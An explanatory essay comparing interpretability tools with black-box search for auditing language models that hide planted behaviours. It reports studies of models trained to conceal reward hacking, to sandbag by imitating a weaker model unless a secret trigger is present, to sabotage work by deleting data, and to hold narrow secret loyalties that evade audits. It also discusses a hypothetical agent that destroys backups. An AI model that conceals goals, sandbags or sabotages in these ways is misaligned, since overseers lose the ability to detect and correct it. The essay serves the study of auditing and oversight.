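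It is less clear whether the difference would show up during an ordinary job. The tendency to delete backups might be a computation that runs only when the disk is full. The weights would still contain it, but the activations on any other job would look normal. An aim that affects everything a model does, such as pleasing whoever grades its work, should be easier to detect from activations on ordinary jobs than a habit that appears only in rare situations.

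Developers reward models for good answers, so a model may learn to give reassuring ones regardless of what it computes internally. They don't normally reward or penalize activations directly. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's tools, warns that the tool would become less useful for audits if developers began rewarding models for harmless-looking activations.

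Amodei also suggests that being able to see inside a model might let testers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the model's safeguards. With search, testers can discover a jailbreak only by trying prompts until one works.

### What goes into each tool and what comes out

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token (2,304 numbers in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B), and each layer of the network adds an adjustment to those numbers. Auditors usually examine these lists, most often from the middle layers.

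| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What an auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | An activation from a middle layer | A ranked list of words | The model is leaning toward these words at this point |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A few active features with strengths and labels | A pattern is present that often accompanies what the label describes |
| Steering vector | Contrasting prompts, and a run to alter | The model's output with and without the change | Pushing the activations this way changes the behavior |
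| Activation explainer | One or more activations, often with a question | A description or answer in words | There is a lead worth checking |
| Before-and-after comparison | Activations of two versions of a model on the same text | Words and altered replies that reflect the difference | The training in between probably involved this subject |

The *logit lens* is the simplest. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

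scores = W_U · norm(h)

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. Amodei describes how Claude finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which helps to produce "Austin". A logit lens on a middle layer might show "Texas", a word that never appears in the answer, but the lens can only show what fits into single tokens.

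*Sparse autoencoders* address a different problem. According to Amodei, most individual neurons respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. The model has more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular combination of numbers, and uses only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

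z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The autoencoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z of feature strengths. In the simplest version, f sets negative values to zero. W_dec holds one direction for each feature, and the autoencoder adds up the directions of the active features to make a copy of the activation, x̂. The first part of the loss penalizes differences between x and x̂, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

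Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4). A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) reproduces it exactly at strength 5. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reproduce it exactly, at strengths 3 and 4. The penalty is 5λ for the single feature and 7λ for the pair, so training favors the single feature.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, with 80 to 320 features active at a time. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common.

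A *steering vector* v is usually the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest replies. The auditor adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

Features can also serve as steering vectors. When Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering gives evidence about cause and effect, but auditors can easily read too much into it. In *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviors, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that models steered toward honesty often confessed to misalignment they didn't have.

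### Asking a model about activations

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves", because someone has to interpret their output. An activation explainer produces sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by training a copy of the target model to answer questions about the target's activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

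h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different layers end up a similar size. The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds of task: answering questions about the target's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after a passage. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 GPU-hours.

One test of the oracle used twenty models trained to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time from activations recorded on prompts that did not mention it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that follow hidden, encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracle's own training included no activations from fine-tuned models. These results support the premise that a secret can leave a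 trace in a model's activations while the model behaves as intended, although the oracle still missed the word about four times in five.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle does more than reconstruct the text the target was reading and answer as any reader would. They taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. The oracle answered open questions about the person correctly about 14% of the time on the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained version, and 35% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku. So it recovers some information that is absent from the text, but not reliably.

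Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracle to express uncertainty, so it often guesses when it has little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers from one family of oracles on safety tasks were too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether an activation contains a concept and whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

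*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to turn an activation into a description and a second to turn the description back into an activation. This provides a partial check on the description, because the second model should recover the original activation less accurately if the description leaves out something important. The descriptions can still contain false claims and vary with the layer, so *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* advises auditors to confirm even recurring themes by other means.

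### Four teams and a planted objective

In an *auditing game*, one group plants a problem in a model and others try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced the format in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Sheshadri and colleagues describe the planted objective as reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues also trained the model to conceal this objective when people tried to draw it out. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

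Amodei, describing what appears to be the same exercise, writes that some teams made productive use of interpretability tools. The game is good evidence that these tools can help find a hidden aim in a model trained to conceal it, but much weaker evidence that auditors need them, because teams can also find a hidden aim through clever prompting. Marks and colleagues introduced one such prompting technique, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may reveal things in the user's voice that it has learned to withhold as the assistant.

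The teams had the advantage of knowing that something was wrong with the model, because their task was to work out what it was. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether anything is wrong and has to decide how long to keep looking.

People can play such a game only once per model, because afterward they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can audit the same model repeatedly. Their agents also uncovered a hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents with other tools on an automated test with an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

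### The traces that narrow training leaves

Researchers usually plant a behavior by fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning can make the planted behavior surprisingly easy to find.

They ran a model from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random texts and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

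δ = h_after − h_before

They averaged δ over the texts for each of the first five tokens. To interpret the averages, they inserted them into a short prompt that makes the model output the closest matching words, and also used them as steering vectors while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats after fine-tuning only on lists of numbers. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

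The method was tested on 33 models with implanted false facts, harmful advice, secret words or a love of cats. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 received the activation results and could send the models up to five prompts. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no access to the activations. The first agent identified specific details in 30% of cases and the second in 1%. With the activation results but no prompts, the agent still identified the general subject in 82% of cases.

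Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about baking, a model can predict the examples a little better by always representing baking. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lies along δ with the original model's value. The fine-tuned models then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning examples. Two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the constant signal had been hurting them there.

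Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the signal. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data reduced it substantially. With equal amounts, no auditing agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means finding the general subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

Test models with planted behaviors may therefore be unrealistically easy to audit by reading their internals. The maintenance agent would have learned its tendency while training on thousands of varied jobs, most of them unrelated to backups, so no constant "backup" signal would reveal it. But this flaw does not explain every result with such models. Karvonen and colleagues made ordinary conversations 90% of the training data for their secret-word models, and the oracle still recovered some of the words.

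The comparison is probably most useful for detecting a narrow change made late in training, for example when a company receives a model that someone else may have tampered with. In some tests, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before its chatbot training, and the planted subject was still visible.

### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's objection

Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he worried that AI could become enormously powerful before then, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

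A month later, Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued against relying on such hopes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and he still finds the reasoning "simple and compelling". But he thinks its supporters demand more rigor from behavioral tests than their own methods can provide. Current tools reproduce activations with errors, and models mix concepts together.

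He also thinks it is very hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism. Researchers would have to know that they hadn't missed one, and it isn't clear whether understanding 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough.

One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. Nanda doubted that the understood parts would be safe to run, because a feature may not mean quite what researchers think, and its exact strength can carry unexplained information.

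Another commenter defended explanation by arguing that research models reveal their secrets in conversation partly because nobody has worked hard on what they say. A commercial model gets much more training to seem friendly, the commenter said, so its internals may be more trustworthy than its answers. Nanda agreed in principle, but said he was looking for behavioral methods that would work despite that training. His suggestions include editing a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded it isn't being tested, and questioning many copies separately to look for inconsistencies.

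Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Anthropic's goal is to detect "most" problems, while Nanda's tentative definition of high reliability is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A scan that caught nine in ten dangerous models would meet the first standard but fall far short of the second. Nanda would still want to use it, because its mistakes should differ from those of behavioral tests, and a deceptive model would have to get past both.

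In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that his team had stopped pursuing complete explanations of models in favor of methods it could validate on concrete tasks. He also told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he is "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one thing, such as whether a statement is false. It needs labeled examples, so the auditor must already know what to look for.

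### Does a feature mean what its label says?

When a feature labeled "expendable data" becomes active while the maintenance agent plans a migration, the auditor learns something important only if the label is right. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports some labels that were plainly wrong. One feature reliably responded to Italian concepts, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

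Other labels are correct but too broad. A feature for mentions of living rooms identified the English texts that contained them almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On French translations it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase. An auditor who relied on such a feature would miss the same idea in another language.

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly tested whether probes work better on sparse autoencoder features than on raw activations, using 113 classification tasks. Adding the feature-based probes to a researcher's toolkit brought no meaningful improvement on average, even when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabeled. They present this as one data point about sparse autoencoders, not a case against the whole approach.

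Features for abstract behavior are less reliable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model and data, between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the words alone.

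They tested 248 of the remaining features with a method close to falsification. A language model guessed what each feature detects. It then wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not activate it. None of the features passed. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed.

The penalty in the loss may be partly responsible. If the feature directions are at right angles, the best solution lowers every strength by λ/2 and sets anything weaker than that to zero. Suppose λ is 1 and an activation contains both a cue, such as the word "wait", and the reasoning itself. Each has an overall strength of 4, but the reasoning is spread evenly over 100 directions at 0.4 each. The penalty reduces the cue to 3.5 and sets all 100 components of the reasoning to zero. An aim like "finish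 on time, no matter what" might well be spread out in the same way, while the word "deadline" would get its own feature.

This is a simplified model, and Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features. Information about reasoning may still be spread across many features. Their standard is also strict, because a feature can fail if a determined adversary finds a few exceptions, even if it would be a useful clue in most audits.

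Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers and made some features much more common than others, as in real models. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, though they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An auditor using autoencoders to look for a rare and dangerous tendency could therefore miss the concepts involved, which may be rare as well.

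They also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some components random or close to random. These scored almost as well as normal autoencoders on standard measures. For how well labels fit the features, for example, they scored 0.87 against 0.90. Researchers therefore can't use these scores as proof that features are meaningful. The result doesn't show that ordinary features are meaningless, because the partly random autoencoders could still learn in their other components.

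Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that critics often test them on the wrong task. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a feature can be useful without corresponding to a step in the model's own computation, and that each claim needs its own evidence. A probe may beat a feature at detecting a known problem, but an auditor who doesn't yet know the problem has nothing to train the probe on. A ready-made list of features can suggest where to look. In one AuditBench case, an auditing agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with the help of features about AI governance and in 1 of 16 without them, although some other tools did better.

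Labels based on the texts that activate a feature describe when it is active, but not how it affects the model's output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead use the model's weights to calculate which words a feature makes more likely, then check the result by removing the feature during a run. In 88–100% of comparisons, removing the feature changed the predicted word's score more than removing a similar-sized feature without such a clear link to words did. But only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models had a clear enough link, and a willingness to sacrifice backups may not correspond to any particular word.

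For the maintenance agent, the auditor could treat the label "expendable data" as a guess and try to refute it. If the label is right, the feature should stay active when the ticket is in French or calls the backups something else, and stay inactive when "temporary" appears in an unrelated text. If the label passes these tests, the auditor can subtract the feature during a run with a full disk and a deadline. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activation, because replacing the whole activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy could itself change the behavior. If the agent then keeps the backups, the feature can influence the decision. If it still deletes them, the label may be wrong, or the model may be able to reach the same decision without the feature.

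## Which approach uncovers behavior that a model hides?

Researchers can compare the two approaches by planting a behavior in a model, training the model not to admit to it, and giving the same auditor different tools. In AuditBench, the largest comparison of this kind, the best search tools found hidden behaviors more often than any tool that reads activations. The results differ when the model's transcripts look harmless, or when the auditor has to find the model's goal rather than a recurring behavior.

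### How AuditBench hides a behavior

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to play PRISM-4, an assistant from an invented company. Each version has one of 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model makes up citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and another favors Russia's interests in policy discussions.

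The team implanted each behavior in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way. Only the document-trained models were therefore trained on descriptions of their own behavior.

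The models often confessed when asked directly. To prevent this, the team collected confessions from another model playing PRISM-4 and rewrote them to remove anything revealing. The milder training taught the models to imitate the rewritten replies. The stronger training, called KTO, also penalized the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

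The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and change its instructions, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. It succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten described the planted behavior. It audited each target 16 times with each tool.

### Search tools came out ahead

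| What the auditor had | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get around the assistant role, in which the model has learned to hide the behavior. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text with no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of its own. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's reply. These techniques gave no improvement over plain chat when the auditor used them by hand. They worked when a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results,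 so the improvement came from searching more widely.

The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the team had trained the target.

| How the target learned the behavior | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9% against 40.2% |
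| Conversations | Milder | About the same (34%) |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Over the whole benchmark, these differences roughly cancel out, but honesty steering did so badly that it pulls down the average. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the other four white-box tools did about three points better than chat alone, though still far worse than the helper-driven tools.

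Text completion's lead is also less general than it seems. With the helper, it succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with the milder training and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall average was 58%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on conversation-trained models. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behavior will readily write another one, but developers can't assume that a dangerous model learned its behavior that way.

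The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then with KTO. The auditor succeeded on them 22.2% of the time across all tools. Neither approach offered much beyond talking to the target. Nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none did more than 2.1 points better.

These figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark. In the original data for KTO, about 11% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, so some targets also wrote the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

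### Two behaviors that chat alone rarely found

One AuditBench model gives skeptical answers about AI regulation, but only when the topic is specific legislation. On the document-trained version with milder training, a sparse autoencoder raised the auditor's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. The tool listed the features active on 50 general questions, and the auditor followed up on the features related to AI governance until the bias became clear.

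Prompting worked better than examining the target's internals, although the internals had provided a real lead in an ordinary conversation, as supporters of explanation would predict. With the helper, prefilling and text completion each found the bias in 15 of 16 runs. Activation oracles, the best white-box tool here, found it in 14.

Another model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic sees nothing unusual. None of the white-box tools helped. Those that read activations may have failed because the general questions they were applied to didn't trigger the computation behind the favoritism.

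User sampling with the helper found this behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder training. When the target had to write the user's messages, it supplied its own trigger by inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the target treated researchers from different companies. The same method might get the hypothetical maintenance agent to write tickets with full disks and deadlines, but only if such tickets were prominent in its training. If they were a few among thousands of varied jobs, the agent would probably write about something else.

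### Why good evidence did not become a correct answer

Several tools produced useful evidence, but the auditor failed to guess correctly from it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Auditors often didn't use the tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper, the auditor never tried text completion. When the auditor could prefill a reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have said anyway.

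Some tools also led auditors away from questions that would have worked. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of these models were trained to commit. Auditors who read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to ask about Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. They found the model that defers to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering did more damage because it produced false confessions, which led auditors to investigate problems that did not exist.

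Even with relevant evidence, auditors had to think of the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The autoencoder listed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which points toward the behavior, but auditors still asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes increasingly excited as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this plainly, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy.

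Evidence also got lost in a test with more dangerous behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on other work, but the team had not trained them to avoid detection. Anthropic's automated auditor tested these three models and two harmless ones using about 700 seed instructions. A researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

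The automated auditor on its own identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had found sabotage by the other two and almost always noted it in its summaries of individual conversations, but it left this out of its overall reports. The two saboteurs' average scores were also no worse than those of the harmless models, which misbehaved in minor ways too. The researcher caught these two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

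### Sandbaggers whose mistakes look honest

A search can fail even when auditors read the transcripts carefully, if the model's misbehavior looks like something harmless. In sandbagging, for example, a model hides its abilities by doing worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to decide which ones did. The first team could also add odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives.

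The better-hidden sandbagger, Cedar, had 70 billion parameters. Unless its instructions began with a secret string of tokens, it imitated a model with 8 billion parameters, including the probability of each next word. Its wrong answers were therefore the kind that a weaker model would give without sandbagging.

The auditing team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and training probes on the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless ones and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". One of the harmless models was the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that do nothing. The auditors expected a larger model to be more capable, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

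The probes, which the auditors had trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, did better. On many of the tests, their scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for the harmless reference model. But the probes also responded to double negatives, and the auditors could not establish what they were measuring. The auditors therefore relied mostly on the transcripts and on how different prompts changed the models' scores, both of which were misleading. They gave little weight to the activations, which pointed to the right answer about Cedar.

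In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. They fine-tuned a model on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score on the whole test jumped. This exposed Cedar as a sandbagger, and the team ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. Later analysis suggests that the method would also have exposed the other sandbagger, but the team ran out of time to apply it to the relevant test. The training also improved some harmless models, so a jump in score did not prove sandbagging.

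The game somewhat favored white-box tools, because the first team was not allowed to train its models against them. Black-box methods can also sometimes detect sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues report that in a practice game with cruder sandbaggers, the auditors caught one of two by reading transcripts and did not wrongly accuse any harmless model. This approach failed when the first team tried seriously to hide the behavior.

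A narrow trigger can also hide behavior from black-box auditors. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a hidden loyalty to a particular party (the principal). Five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the condition that activates it. Petri didn't reliably distinguish these models from untrained ones either, because the loyal behavior never occurred in its conversations. Detection rose modestly, and only when the auditors knew who the principal was. By contrast, the best black-box tools found more than half of AuditBench's behaviors, so their success depends heavily on how easily the auditor can come across the trigger.

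### Finding a motive

An AuditBench auditor has to name a model's habit. The reward-hacking model from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues has dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes and asking for tips, and its auditor has to find the single motive behind them.

The AI auditors built by Bricken and colleagues solved this game 13% of the time when they worked alone. They tended to fixate on their first ideas. The success rate rose to 42% when many auditors worked in parallel and another agent pooled their findings. But just four independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success 43% of the time, so pooling many attempts probably still lost some correct answers among the wrong ones.

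Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the target's training data were both important to these successes. The three human teams that succeeded also had access to the model and its training data, and they found the motive by locating the data that revealed it. The human team that failed could only send prompts to the model. So the game shows that more access helps, but not how much of the benefit came from reading the model's internals.

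In May 2026, Anthropic repeated the game without the training data. Auditors with natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into descriptions, found the motive 12–15% of the time. Without them, auditors succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is probably the clearest advantage for explanation in any of these comparisons. But the test used a single model, which Anthropic calls a toy, and auditors with the autoencoders still failed most of the time.

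### Retraining the target to make it talk

Some newer methods don't fit neatly into either approach, because the auditor needs the model's weights but reads its words rather than its activations. The one-example training that exposed Cedar is a simple case.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained about 600 models, each with a known behavior. They also trained one small set of additional weights, the adapter, that makes any of these models describe its own behavior when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same original. On AuditBench, auditors with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues now report different figures for the older tools, including 58% for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it looks.

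The adapter also gave a weak signal on the models from the sandbagging game. With it attached, they described sandbagging in 33.0% of their replies, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. A copy of the reward-hacking model revealed 16 of 52 odd habits with the adapter and 2 without it. But the model never mentioned the motive behind the habits, which was to get a high score from the system that graded it.

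These methods have limits that matter for real audits. Correct reports fell from 22–26% of replies to 8–10% when the original model on which Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter already had the planted behavior. Developers auditing a new model would often face this problem, because they may have no clean earlier version to start from. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that one of its methods, which compares a fine-tuned model with a reference version, improved substantially on earlier methods for AuditBench's document-trained models but did little better than the baseline on the conversation-trained ones.

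### How far can we trust the comparison?

The white-box tools did worse than the black-box tools on AuditBench despite two likely advantages. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's internals, which should make planted behaviors easier to find there than natural ones. The training against confession also targeted prompts and prefills, which should have handicapped the black-box tools. The objection that planted quirks are not natural misalignment therefore doesn't obviously help the case for explanation.

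One commenter on the online post announcing the benchmark from Sheshadri and colleagues called the results "a meaningful negative update" on using interpretability for audits. The commenter still thought interpretability was relatively likely to help detect coherent misalignment, meaning a consistent aim rather than an isolated quirk, but knew of no strong evidence for that. Another replied that the results are mostly evidence against today's tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what they could do with a model's internals. Later results with natural language autoencoders give both views some support, because this better tool did find a consistent aim, but not often.

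The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and many of its failures happened because it did not use a tool or think of a hypothesis. A stronger auditor might gain more from a long, noisy list of features than from reading another hundred replies. But it would also write better prompts, so these results don't show which approach would benefit more from a stronger auditor.

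A less obvious problem is that AuditBench's tools differed both in whether they used outputs or activations and in whether the auditor could choose the subject. The best black-box tools let the auditor choose a subject and have a helper write up to 100 prompts about it. The autoencoders, the logit lens and the activation oracles used only activations from 50 fixed, general questions. An oracle applied to activations from 100 conversations about AI companies might well reveal the favoritism toward Anthropic. The results show that directed search worked better than a fixed report, but they don't quite show that outputs are more informative than activations.

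The scoring was also generous. Every target had a planted behavior, and the auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer who received ten different warnings about each new model, with no idea which was right, would soon stop reading them. The sandbagging game was more realistic because it included harmless models, and its auditors did worst on those.

We also can't be sure that every target model has its planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their main models showed their behavior more than the original Llama did. But they also released smaller versions based on Qwen, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only 7 of 13 of these passed a stricter test. To pass, a model had to show its behavior in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often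 than an unmodified Qwen. If some of the main models also show their behavior only weakly, part of the auditor's apparent failure is due to the targets.

The main limitation for this comparison is that most of AuditBench's behaviors are neither rare nor catastrophic. Flattery, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment appear in ordinary replies, so chat alone reliably finds them. Even the favoritism toward Anthropic appears as soon as someone mentions working there. Nothing in the benchmark resembles an agent that destroys backups in one job out of 100,000. The saboteurs studied by Treutlein and colleagues were dangerous enough, but they made no effort to hide, and the audit could elicit their sabotage with ordinary-looking coding tasks.

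### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would start with agents that learn a dangerous behavior as a side effect of training. For example, researchers could train many maintenance agents in varied practice environments, rewarding some for finishing migrations without checking the backups. They would never show the agents examples or descriptions of deleting backups. They would then use the known trigger to confirm which agents delete backups, and train some of those agents to deny it. The test would also need a similar number of harmless agents, some with odd habits.

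The jobs available to auditors would contain the trigger at different rates, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. A strong auditor would examine each agent in four conditions: with chat alone, with search tools, with white-box tools that read the agent's internals, and with both kinds of tools. It would have the same computing budget each time and no access to the training data. It could choose the subjects for the search tools and the conversations to analyze with the white-box tools. At the end, it would give one verdict on each agent, with a penalty for accusing a harmless one.

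This would take many more behaviors than AuditBench has. Researchers would need about 100 independent cases per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 60% one at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer would be enough if every condition used the same agents. Repeating each audit 16 times makes the result for each agent more precise but doesn't add independent cases.

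The most informative result would be how quickly each method gets worse as the trigger becomes rarer. Search should get worse unless near misses or other clues lead the auditor toward a full disk and a deadline. If the tendency to sacrifice backups affects the agent's activations during ordinary jobs, tools that read the agent's internals should do about as well when the trigger's frequency is 1 in a million as when it is 1 in 100. If those tools get worse as quickly as search does, the tendency is probably inactive until the trigger appears, and the auditor would have to find the trigger before the tools could detect the tendency.

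## What does a clean result show about rare catastrophes?

Suppose testers run the hypothetical maintenance agent on 300,000 varied jobs and it deletes no backups. They can be 95% confident that the agent deletes backups in fewer than 1 in 100,000 jobs of that kind. Whether they can conclude more depends largely on what kind of failure they might have missed.

### Near misses and isolated triggers

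Many rare failures have milder versions that are much more common. An agent that deletes backups under enough pressure will probably open the backup folder under slightly less. Other failures have an isolated trigger and give no warning until every part of the trigger is present. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on work at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet. The model behaves exactly as its developers want unless it concludes that the year is 2032, in which case it does something completely different.

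In a hypothetical comparison of two agents, the conditions for the first are a full disk, a deadline and an absent engineer. The conditions for the second are three clues that together convince it that the year is 2032.

| Conditions in place | Agent that gives way under pressure | Agent that waits for 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Opens the backup folder in 0.1% of runs | Opens the backup folder in 0.1% of runs |
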